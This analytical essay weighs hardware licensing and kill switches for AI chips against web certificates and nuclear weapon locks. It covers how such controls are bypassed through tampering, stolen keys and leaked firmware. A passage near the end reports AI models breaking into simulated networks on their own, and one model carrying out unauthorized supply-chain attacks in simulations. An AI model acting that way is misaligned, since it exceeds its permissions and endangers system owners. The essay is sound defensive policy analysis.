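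The servers also failed without anyone attacking them. On August 23, 2018, the nonprofit certificate authority Let's Encrypt changed a setting and began rejecting valid requests for certificate status. Let's Encrypt's *2018.08.23 OCSP Responder Incident* (2018) reports that this affected 90% of the traffic reaching its own servers for an hour and 46 minutes. Most replies already stored elsewhere on the network were unaffected. If browsers had blocked every site whose certificate status they couldn't check, this minor configuration error could have made many websites unreachable.

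Let's Encrypt forgot to renew a certificate that it used to sign some OCSP replies, and the certificate expired on June 4, 2020. According to its *2020.06.08 Delegated OCSP Signer Expiration for Alternate Chains* (2020), nobody there knew until an outside security firm reported the problem four days later, and replacing the certificate took another day. The replies were not due to expire until December, but software could no longer verify them. An authorizer for AI chips would have the same weakness if any certificate in its own signing system could expire.

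Engineers tried a form of hard fail that made the website responsible for supplying proof of its certificate's status. With OCSP stapling, the site fetches its own status reply and sends it along with the certificate. A site could also request a certificate marked "Must Staple", which told browsers to refuse the connection if the reply was missing. This arrangement is close to offline licensing, since the party that wants to keep running has to collect fresh authorization. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, from ISRG, the organization behind Let's Encrypt, says Must Staple failed because few browsers supported it and popular web server programs handled the replies in ways that risked taking sites offline. The idea was sound, but it required every site's software to fetch renewals reliably.

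Soft fail didn't protect sites from a mistaken revocation, either. In October 2016 the authority GlobalSign revoked one certificate that it no longer needed, but an error in preparing its OCSP replies made some browsers treat several others, on which customers' certificates depended, as revoked too. Mathews (2016), in *GlobalSign SSL certificate incorrectly showing "revoked"*, warned other network operators that morning that most browsers gave users no way past the resulting error. GlobalSign acted quickly, but browsers and servers had stored the false replies. TechCentral.ie's *GlobalSign cert revocation error leaves websites inaccessible* quotes the company's estimate that the replies would take four days to expire.

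The damage may have been limited, since Fastly, which delivers web pages for other companies, saw no notable drop in traffic. But a mistaken kill signal to AI chips could also keep them shut down after it was corrected, unless the authorizer had a tested way to restart them.

### Sending the list to everyone

In 2012 Langley announced that Chrome would stop most live revocation checks. The checks were ineffective and slow. A successful check took about 0.3 seconds at the median and nearly a second on average. Chrome would instead receive a short list of important revocations through its ordinary update system.

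A list of revoked certificates sent in advance is harder to block than a live check. An attacker can defeat the live check by interfering only during the attack. To block the list, the attacker has to keep the update from the victim continuously from the moment the certificate is revoked, which few people running a fake hotspot could do.

A full list of revoked certificates was difficult to distribute because of its size. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley wrote that a quick search had found 4.2 million revocations, which would take up 39 megabytes. He expected about 35 million within five years, or roughly 300 megabytes for every user to download and keep up to date. Most revocations happened for administrative reasons and could have been left out, but certificate authorities mostly didn't say which ones mattered.

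Chips wouldn't have this problem, because each chip needs to check only whether it should stop. But they would lose the main benefit, because an owner could block every update simply by keeping the chip offline.

### From years to days

In his 2011 post, Langley had suggested a different solution, in which certificates would be valid for only a few days and servers would collect new ones automatically. Browsers could then ignore revocation, and nobody would notice if an authority's systems went down for six hours. To revoke a certificate, the authority would "just stop renewing it", which is almost exactly how Petrie describes withdrawing a chip's license.

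The web has been moving slowly in that direction. Let's Encrypt switched off OCSP on August 6, 2025, and now publishes revocations only as lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Each check revealed to the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting, and a government could have forced the authority to record it. Chip owners might have a similar worry, because renewal requests would show the authorizer how heavily they were using their chips.

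The other reason was the work of running the service, which handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year. A delivery network donated by Akamai answered most of these requests from stored copies, so Let's Encrypt's own servers received only 15,000 a second. Petrie's design would need about 23,000 signatures a second for a million chips, and stored copies wouldn't help, since each license fits only one nonce. A well-funded authorizer could probably manage that load, but it would have to keep a large service running without interruption.

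In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made six-day certificates available to everyone. They last 160 hours, slightly less than Petrie's example license on a 1.7 GHz chip. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that revocation is unreliable, so an attacker can keep using a stolen key until its certificate expires. With an ordinary Let's Encrypt certificate, that can take up to 90 days. The short certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt doesn't plan to make them the default, because many site owners haven't fully automated their renewals.

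The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for the whole industry. In April 2025 its members voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in steps from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted in favor, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five issuers abstained. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists the steps, and DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* confirms that the first took effect on schedule.

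| Certificates issued from | Longest permitted lifetime |
| --- | --- |
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) says that revocation can fail even when no messages are blocked, because it depends on several parties who often don't act. The rules require certificate authorities to revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, but they don't consistently do so, even when everyone knows which certificates are faulty. Expiry doesn't need anybody to act. The Forum calls expiry dates and browsers' enforcement of them "incredibly reliable", and relying on revocation alone "untenable".

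Certificate authorities have been able to reuse a check that an applicant controls a domain for up to 398 days, but that limit will fall to 10 days by 2029. Without that change, an authority could keep renewing a certificate for someone who no longer controlled the domain. A chip authorizer that renewed licenses without a new location check or inspection could likewise keep renewing them for smuggled chips.

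The web still has little experience with certificate lifetimes as short as Petrie's. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, last updated in July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt chose that length in 2015 to push site owners to automate renewal while leaving them enough time to renew by hand. It plans to reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

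### When nobody renews

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its data services. O2 used software from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson to track phones' locations and manage their connections. Ericsson had written a security certificate permanently into the software, and the certificate had just expired.

Ofcom, the British regulator, found in *O2 network outage* (2019) that the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. The total was about 32 million including customers of companies that resell O2's service, according to ITPro's *O2 outage*. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* adds that the failure affected London's transport timetable service and some hospital trusts.

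SoftBank's 4G network in Japan failed within ten minutes of O2's. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that carriers in 11 countries went down at the same time. SoftBank had two switching centers that could take over from each other, but every Ericsson switch in both ran the same software and so had the same expiry date. Customers who lost 4G overloaded the older 3G network, making it hard to use too. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted about 30.6 million affected lines over four hours and 25 minutes. SoftBank recovered by going back to an older version of the software.

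O2 couldn't have renewed the certificate in time because Ericsson had never told it the certificate existed. Ofcom judged O2's testing robust, but the tests weren't designed to find this kind of error. Engineers took about 12 hours to identify a working fix. Ericsson could probably have found the fault by running a test switch with its clock set a year ahead. A chipmaker could test any date-dependent part of a licensing system the same way.

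Chromecasts are small devices that play video and music from a phone on a television or speaker. Google's app uses a chain of certificates to check that a device is genuine. One certificate in the chain for the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio expired on March 9, 2025, after ten years, and owners found their devices labeled "untrusted".

Many owners followed Google's troubleshooting advice and reset their devices to factory settings, which made things worse. Thomson explains in The Register that the reset erased the Wi-Fi password, so the device couldn't download a repair, and the app couldn't set it up again because of the same expired certificate. Google (2025) began releasing a fix on March 13 and declared the disruption over on March 17, but some owners who had reset their devices waited until March 20 for a new version of the app. Google did not say how many devices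 were affected. The replacement certificate expires in 2045.

These failures are a poor guide to how weekly licenses would fail, because neither product had a working routine for renewal. With weekly licenses, an operator would practice renewal constantly and discover a fault within days, but would also have only days to repair it. The danger is greater for rarely used parts of the system, such as a ten-year certificate that protects the authorizer's servers. If that certificate expired, the authorizer could be unable to deliver licenses to any chip.

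### How far the comparison holds

The web's experience strongly supports one part of the case for dead-man chips. Browser makers and certificate authorities spent years trying to make revocation messages reliable against people who could block them, then voted with no objections to rely more on expiry. They also kept revocation, in the form of lists, because a stolen key can still be used for weeks even when certificates last only 47 days.

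Web certificates are much weaker evidence on whether expiry would hold against a chip's owner. A browser checks expiry dates to protect its user from impostors, so the user has good reason to leave the check alone. In a licensed chip, the check may be meant to stop the person who holds the hardware. Android Authority's *Here's how you can fix Chromecast authentication errors before Google does* (2025), published within two days of the Chromecast failure, describes a mild example. Owners could set up a device they had reset by changing their phone's date back to March 8. They were ordinary people who wanted to watch television, and they could get around the check because it relied on a clock they controlled.

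Renewal is also easier for website owners than it would be for many chip owners. An online server can get a free certificate automatically, and if one authority is down or refuses, the owner can try another. The operator of an air-gapped data center would have to carry licenses in by hand, and would probably have only one authorizer to ask. The ease of frequent renewal on the web therefore doesn't show that it would be easy for chips.

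When a website's certificate expires, Chrome shows a warning and suggests checking the computer's clock, as text/plain's *Inspecting Certificates in Chrome* describes. A visitor who accepts the risk can usually click through to the site, so for many sites a forgotten renewal is a nuisance rather than a shutdown. A chip designer can't give owners a similar override, because smugglers would use it too.

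## How well each design resists tampering

If a chip has no override, a smuggler can try to create one. This takes almost no skill with a kill-signal chip, because keeping the chip offline is enough. If the chip has to stay online, the smuggler can filter its traffic or damage the part that receives commands, and the chip keeps computing normally.

To get around a dead-man switch, the chip's holder has to trick the authorizer into issuing licenses, forge them, or alter the chip so that it runs without any. A trick has to work again at every renewal. A forger needs the authorizer's private key or a flaw in the signature method, but could then supply licenses to every chip that accepts that key. The holder has to alter each chip separately, but only once.

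That repetition matters because a few unlocked chips are of little use. Petrie aims only to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in less than 12 days, while 100 would take more than three years. A laboratory that needs a week of careful work to unlock each chip is therefore not much of a threat unless it can speed up.

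### How much an attacker will spend

CNAS distinguishes attackers by how much they will spend and how much they mind getting caught. In the definitions that O'Gara and colleagues reproduce, attackers in a minimally adversarial setting spend little and are "very averse" to discovery. Covert attackers will spend substantial sums but want to avoid getting caught. Open attackers will spend very large sums and don't care whether they are caught. An attacker can be an ordinary company trying to get around a regulation.

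Either switch should work against a company that fears discovery and spends little on tampering. CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips, which show a permanent mark after any attempt to alter them, could be enough against covert attackers if inspectors can occasionally examine the chips. This would deter a data center that expects inspections, but it wouldn't protect chips that have already disappeared, which have to be hard to alter.

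The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars, expert hardware engineers and no government backing. Spread over 10,000 chips, that budget comes to $100,000 a chip, two to three times the value of each chip smuggled into China in 2024. A lock that cost that much per chip to break would probably make commercial smuggling unprofitable, but the secret project could still afford to break it.

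His harder case is a state that holds the chips and attacks them openly. It may have insiders at the companies that design and make the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. He calls this the "ambitious" threat model and doesn't show that his design would survive it.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo proposing chips that could enforce international agreements on AI, sets a stricter standard. There must be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even with highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently ruining the chip. The memo rates the parts needed to meet this standard at levels 2 to 6 on a standard nine-point scale of technical readiness. Its target is at least level 7, a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

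### Firmware, licenses and meters

In any design that runs its checks in firmware, secure boot and rollback protection keep an attacker from simply replacing that firmware. The attacker then needs a flaw in genuinely signed firmware or help from someone inside the manufacturer. Petrie points out that an employee could plant a weakness in the firmware or produce an altered version, so the manufacturer's signing key needs as much protection as the regulator's. The think tank IFP says in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that there are many cheap ways to tamper with controls that don't rely on secure hardware.

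License numbers and nonces stop an owner from using a license twice on one chip. Each chip also needs an identity that its owner can't change, because a thousand chips that all reported the same identity could share a single license.

Meters are harder to protect, because an attacker with access to the hardware can interfere with the wires that carry the count. Petrie suggests that the chip compare several readings and discard the rest of its license if they disagree, though a faulty meter would then stop the chip even without tampering. An attacker could also target the step that compares the count with the allowance, or the part that halts the chip. Petrie would tie the comparison to an operation that the chip performs constantly and can't easily do without. For licenses that expire on a date, the flexHEG memo proposes putting the chip's clock behind the same tamper detection as everything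 else.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers, so Nvidia made its new GeForce RTX 3060 mine Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, at half its normal speed. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, describes the limiter as essentially a software security system that would work only as long as nobody defeated it.

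According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia had said that a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software through which a computer uses the card) would keep owners from removing the mining limit. The company had also said that owners couldn't get around the limit by going back to an older driver.

A month later Nvidia released a test version of a new driver that removed the limit. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes the company as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew it, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that many copies were already available elsewhere online.

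The driver was genuine, so the miners didn't have to break the handshake or steal a key. Blocking older drivers didn't help because the faulty one was the newest. Licensing in firmware could fail the same way. An authorizer can normally refuse licenses to owners who won't update, but refusing has no effect if the faulty version no longer checks for them.

A company enforcing an export control would presumably check its releases more carefully than one trying to please gamers. But to test chips, its engineers would still need versions that run without licenses, and one of those could leak.

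### Altering the chip itself

Petrie's 2025 design puts the checks in the circuitry, so an attacker has to interfere with the circuits. One method, called glitching, is to disturb the chip's voltage or shine a laser on it to try to make a circuit skip a check. Another is to cut and rebuild the chip's microscopic wiring with a focused ion beam.

Petrie would add detectors that cancel a block's allowance when they sense a glitch, and vary the timing of the checks so that one disturbance can't hit them all. He relies partly on small features to protect against editing, since those on the most advanced chips are smaller than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve. He would also place the security transistors right beside the ones that do essential work, so that a slip during editing damages the chip.

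O'Gara and colleagues see some trends making tampering easier and others making it harder. Ion-beam tools and the electron microscopes used to map a chip are getting cheaper, and machine learning has improved the methods for extracting secrets from a chip's power use and other emissions. But chips are also getting denser and gaining layers, which makes a particular circuit harder to find.

That density also makes it harder for the defender to find a weakness hidden in the chip during design or manufacture. Petrie would audit the final design, then take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips. A sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip if 1% of the chips were altered, but it would almost certainly miss an alteration to ten chips in a million. An alteration in the design files would be in every chip, but the defender would have to recognize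 it among 80 billion transistors.

The chip could also sit in an enclosure that detects intrusion and responds to it. Some commercial security devices already delete their keys when they detect an intrusion, and O'Gara and colleagues list harsher responses, such as burning the chip with a thin layer of reactive material. But researchers have developed most of these protections for smart cards and small controllers. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a secure enclosure also has to let heat escape. The sensors need power during transit too, so the flexHEG memo suggests keeping the chips powered while they are shipped, as is done with refrigerated goods.

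Many processors already have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off area that protects sensitive work from the rest of the machine. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) says that current TEEs aren't secure against physical attacks.

Some evidence also suggests that people will modify hardware on an industrial scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers, though such conversions are much cruder than editing a circuit.

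### Do thousands of blocks favor the defender?

An attacker usually has to succeed only once to compromise a computer system. Petrie argues that thousands of security blocks reverse this advantage, because an attacker would have to get past every block without damaging the chip.

Suppose an attacker can defeat any one block with probability p, a failed attempt ruins the chip, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of unlocking a chip with n blocks is then p<sup>n</sup>.

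| Chance of defeating one block | Chance of unlocking 1,000 blocks | Chance of unlocking 10,000 blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

The argument works very well against an attacker who succeeds on 99% of attempts, but much less well against one who fails only once in 10,000. Elsewhere in the paper, Petrie writes that an attacker would need to disable only "the majority" of the blocks. If just over half of 1,000 blocks were enough, the attacker with a 99% success rate would unlock about one chip in 150.

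If a failed attempt does no damage, the attacker can try again, and the defense depends on how long the work takes. Unlocking 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each takes ten million successful edits. At one minute per edit, that would take one machine 19 years and a hundred machines about ten weeks. Nobody knows whether a minute is realistic, but the people running a billion-dollar project would have a strong reason to automate the job.

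The larger problem is that the blocks on a chip are not fully independent. If they are copies of one design, they all share any logical flaw in it. They also accept licenses signed with the same private key and draw on the same power supply. An attacker might also find a path through the chip that no block controls, then rewrite a program to use only that path. Petrie proposes auditing the layout until every path passes through several blocks.

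Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared flaw defeats every block. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of finding such a flaw, adding more blocks can't reduce the chance of a break-in below 1 in 100. The flaw would also let the attacker break into every chip of that model, and the manufacturer couldn't repair the circuits in chips it had already sold.

Petrie proposes reducing this risk by mixing several kinds of block. If each kind could cripple the chip by itself, an attacker would need a separate flaw in every kind. Two kinds with a 1% risk each would have a combined risk of 1 in 10,000, provided the same engineers hadn't made the same mistake in both.

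Blocks that use no cryptography may be weaker than they look. Petrie estimates that an attacker would need about a year to guess a license after the chip had been in use for five years, but this assumes that the attacker accepts whatever selection of secret bits the block requires. An attacker who could wait for an easier selection would need far less time.

Having thousands of blocks on a chip helps the defender when an attacker has to attack them one at a time, as with an ion beam. It helps little against an attack on something that all the blocks share. Repetition helps kill signals even less, because taking the chip offline cuts off a thousand receivers as easily as one.

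### Stolen and destroyed keys

The authorizer's private key is the most valuable thing the blocks share. What an attacker gains from it depends on the design.

| | License key | Kill-signal key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker steals it | The attacker can keep chips running | The attacker can stop other people's chips |
| An attacker destroys every copy | All the chips eventually stop | Nobody can stop a chip by command |

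Theft of a license key would be hard to undo in Petrie's 2025 design, because nobody can replace the public key wired into each chip. Chips already sold would accept the thief's licenses until the chips stopped working.

Petrie recommends hardware security modules, devices that hold a key and sign messages without revealing it. He also recommends quorum signing, in which several independent parties must cooperate to produce a valid license. The chip could require several signatures, or the parties could each hold a share of one key and compute a single signature together. In his 2024 paper, he suggested requiring perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators to take part.

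With nine regulators, a two-thirds rule requires six signatures. A thief would have to compromise six regulators, but a saboteur could stop all signing by disabling four, since only five would remain. Requiring eight signatures would make theft harder but sabotage easier, because disabling two regulators would be enough. In general, if k of n parties must sign, a thief has to compromise k of them and a saboteur has to disable n − k + 1.

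The best value of k depends on the design. A saboteur could cause a mass false stop of licensed chips, but only a thief could cause one with kill signals. An authorizer who mainly feared a mass false stop would therefore require fewer signatures for a license than for a kill signal.

People could approve each kill signal in person, but a million of Petrie's chips might need 23,000 licenses a second, which computers would have to sign automatically. If all nine regulators ran the same software, one flaw in it could let a thief get all nine signatures.

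Using a separate key for each batch of chips also limits the damage from a stolen key. If the authorizer used 50 keys for 50 equal batches, a thief who took one would control 2% of the chips. But this helps only if the authorizer stores the keys separately. It is also awkward when public keys are wired into the circuit, since each new key would need a new mask, the stencil used to print a layer of the chip.

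### AI models that break into networks

A license authorizer has to keep its signing machines reachable, and AI models have recently become much better at breaking into networks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests this on simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a much harder test on a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of these OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

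Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also notes that nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.

An authorizer would presumably have staff watching for intruders, which should make its network harder to break into. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes tests on real software and hardware, reports that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges but solved none in the top "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17% of hard challenges.

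However, an intruder could misuse the key without extracting it. A hardware security module signs whatever its controlling computer sends, so an intruder who took over that computer could get licenses signed for smuggled chips until somebody noticed. One fraudulent kill signal could stop every chip, but the authorizer can keep the key for signing kill signals offline until it is needed, and a remote intruder can't reach it while it is offline. Better AI attackers are therefore a greater threat to licensing than to kill signals, as long as a person sends the signal. An automatic monitor would lose this protection because it would need constant access to its key.

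AI attackers could also target the manufacturer. In September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In such an attack, the intruder inserts harmful code into software that the target will later install. If that software were a chip's firmware, the manufacturer might sign it without noticing the harmful code, much as Nvidia released its own faulty driver.

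Safeguards on commercial models offer only temporary protection because open-weight models soon catch up. The institute found earlier in 2026 that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Chips with security blocks would take years to become common, so their authorizer should plan for attackers with much better models than today's.

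Ordinary precautions would still stop many attacks. Martin writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests last summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but found that none of the weaknesses involved were new (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

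### Letting people try to break it

Most of these estimates come from reasoning about designs on paper. O'Gara and colleagues note that engineers haven't extensively tested existing tamper protections on AI training chips. CNAS proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of today's AI chips, along with government programs that would pay people to attack new mechanisms. Petrie wants testers with no ties to the manufacturers, who have an interest in developing the mechanism cheaply.

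A useful test of Petrie's blocks would give several teams real chips, the full design and different budgets. It should measure the cost of unlocking the first chip and the hundredth, because a steep fall would mean the attack could spread to thousands. The unlocked chips would also have to complete a long training run without errors. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with FPGAs, the reprogrammable chips El-Hadedy built his gate on, if chipmakers won't cooperate. Tests on FPGAs could expose logical flaws and ungated paths, but couldn't show how hard it is to edit the circuits of a finished AI chip.

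If unlocking the hundredth chip still cost more than $100,000, licensing would probably withstand tampering by smugglers. The result would be weaker evidence that it could withstand tampering by a state, which could spend more than any test budget and might already know of a flaw that the teams missed.

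## Nuclear weapons: locks that need a code and a system that acts on silence

The United States and the Soviet Union both had to decide what should happen to a nuclear weapon if its users lost contact with their government. The United States fitted many of its weapons with locks that open only when someone enters a code. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on an order to launch if the leadership stopped responding during an attack.

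Both had to meet both demands of what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. An article in War on the Rocks explains that the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories, the American laboratory that developed many of the safeguards, adds in *Always/Never*, a piece about its documentary, that "never" has to cover accidents, broken equipment, human mistakes and malice. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which the political scientist Scott Sagan says that the military commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

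The dilemma corresponds to the two errors a chip can make. A false stop is like a weapon failing to fire when ordered (a failure of "always"), and a failure to stop is like a weapon firing without an order (a failure of "never"). A lock makes firing without an order less likely, but it can also keep a weapon from firing when ordered if the lock breaks or the code is unavailable.

### A lock inside the weapon

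In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, toured American nuclear sites in Europe with members of Congress. At a West German airbase he saw German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs, with a young American soldier guarding them. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*).

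That same year, Sandia developed a better method, the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until somebody enters the right number. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) committed the government to putting these locks on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. President Kennedy chose the largest of five versions of the program offered by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who expected it to cost about $23 million and to finish in August 1964.

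Wiesner listed four things such a lock might do, in order of difficulty. It could stop one deranged person, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, stop troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought the available equipment would probably stop the deranged person and would deter the troops. Protection against seizure needed more research, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

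The first locks were simple. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch that had to receive a preset number. Bombs that were hard to modify would instead get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, which the bomb needed to work.

Later versions are more elaborate, though much about them is secret. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin pieced together what he could from public documents. He reports codes of six or 12 digits and a weapon that permanently disables itself after too many wrong attempts. A six-digit code has only a million possibilities, so without that limit a thief could keep guessing, as Matt Blaze did with the Clipper Chip. If a weapon allowed ten attempts, a thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the code.

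The same limit would be dangerous in an AI chip, because anyone who could send the chip bad licenses could destroy it. A government would rather disable a nuclear weapon than let a thief use it, but a chip's lawful owner would not accept losing the chip for the same reason. Chips also don't need the limit, because nobody can guess a modern digital signature, however many tries they get.

Designers also had to stop people from wiring around the lock. Bellovin found that bypassing early PALs was difficult but possible, and that some carried false markings to confuse anyone without the manual. Newer weapons have a tamper-resistant skin, and he found no sign that anyone can bypass the latest type of PAL. He concludes that the lock should block a path that every detonation has to take, and that the vital secret should not be inside the device, where an attacker could find it by taking the device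 apart.

Petrie's security blocks follow both rules, but the first rule is harder to apply to a chip than to a bomb. A bomb has to deliver a burst of electrical energy to its detonators, so designers know where to put the lock. A processor may have many ways to do the same calculation, and each one needs a block that controls it.

### Who holds the code

If a weapon's custodians lose contact with headquarters before they have the code, the weapon stays locked. Wiesner acknowledged this but told Kennedy it was a matter of communication and management. Any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, the government could give it to the American custodian in the field, which would restore "the state of readiness and control that exists today".

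The weapon would be as easy to use, and as poorly protected, as it was before it had a lock. How well a lock tolerates an outage therefore depends on who already has the code. The authorizer of a licensed chip makes much the same decision when it lets a hospital keep a month of spare licenses.

Copies of the codes also have to survive an attack on the people who hold them. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian militaries held all the codes needed to order an all-out strike, although many people believed that only the two presidents could supply them. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman, America's land-based intercontinental missile, and later told Burr that two members of a Minuteman crew could have composed a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force.

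Spreading codes widely protects against losing them but gives more insiders the power to misuse them. Petrie's encrypted backups of the signing keys would carry some of the same risk, although quorum signing would reduce it.

Installation also took much longer than Wiesner had planned. According to Bellovin, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, ten years after the target date. In 1981, half of the PALs in service were still mechanical combination locks. These delays occurred even though Kennedy's government owned every weapon it wanted to modify, so chip designers who expect to start with a simple mechanism and replace it quickly may be too optimistic.

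The military had resisted the locks, partly because it feared they would make weapons less reliable. Bellovin thinks the generals accepted them because locked weapons could go near the front line, since Soviet troops might capture them but couldn't use them. Supporters of the Chip Security Act make a similar argument about selling chips to more countries.

The United States offered the Soviets PAL technology in 1971, but they declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". In Bellovin's account, the Soviets divided control between the military, the KGB and a political officer.

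### A system that acts when contact is lost

A coded lock doesn't help a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war. In the 1970s Soviet engineers started work on a way to retaliate even if that happened. The description that follows is from Blair, who learned how the system worked from Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials confirmed key details.

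1. In a crisis, the General Staff, which runs the armed forces, sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it allows the station to act on its own.
2. Devices at the station monitor its communications with the General Staff and watch for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If contact breaks and the sensors detect explosions, the equipment composes a launch order, complete with unlock codes. It transmits the order through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
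4. Command rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves. They carry radio transmitters and fly for about 30 minutes over the missile fields, sending the order directly to the nuclear missiles below.

The Soviets tested the last two steps on November 13, 1984. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a much larger missile, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence saw two launches 40 minutes apart and at first noticed nothing unusual. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who had made the troubled system work.

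The system was meant to launch only if someone had activated it, its sensors had detected explosions and communications had gone silent. Suppose that on a given day there was one chance in 100 of an accidental break in communications and one in 100,000 of a false report of explosions. If the two were unrelated, both would happen on the same day about once in ten million days. But a single event could have caused both the silence and the sensor reading, such as an accidental explosion near Moscow that also cut the cables.

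A chip designer might also want to require a second condition besides silence before a chip shuts down, so that a cut cable wouldn't stop a hospital's chips. But a smuggler controls the chip's surroundings and can keep whatever sign the designer has chosen from reaching it. It would have been harder to hide a nuclear attack on Moscow from Perimeter's sensors.

### How automatic it was

Blair called Perimeter a doomsday machine. He wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out certain mechanical procedures, but the rest was "totally automated". RAND also describes an automated system that can launch without oversight from national leaders, and treats a false indication of attack from that system as one of three main paths to accidental nuclear war.

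In other accounts, the team has more to do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, commenting on a magazine article about Perimeter, describes a system that passes the authority to retaliate to one man in a hidden bunker. The article on Yarynich calls it "partially automatic". The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* notes that experts described it for years as entirely automatic and still disagree.

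Drawing partly on a book by Yarynich, Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet missiles couldn't carry out a launch order in peacetime. The country's leaders first had to authorize a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but didn't itself order a launch. The command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

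In the 1980s, according to Soviet documents that Podvig cites, officials discussed letting this post launch automatically. They considered switching on the automatic mode in a period of threat and telling the Americans they had done so. The idea didn't win enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

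Documents about the decision are stronger evidence than the recollections Blair gathered, though Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary. He also says outsiders don't know how much freedom the operators had. A crew told to send the order once three lights came on would have been little different from a machine, but one that could refuse might have prevented a war. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single explosion, because they would probably have taken it for an accident.

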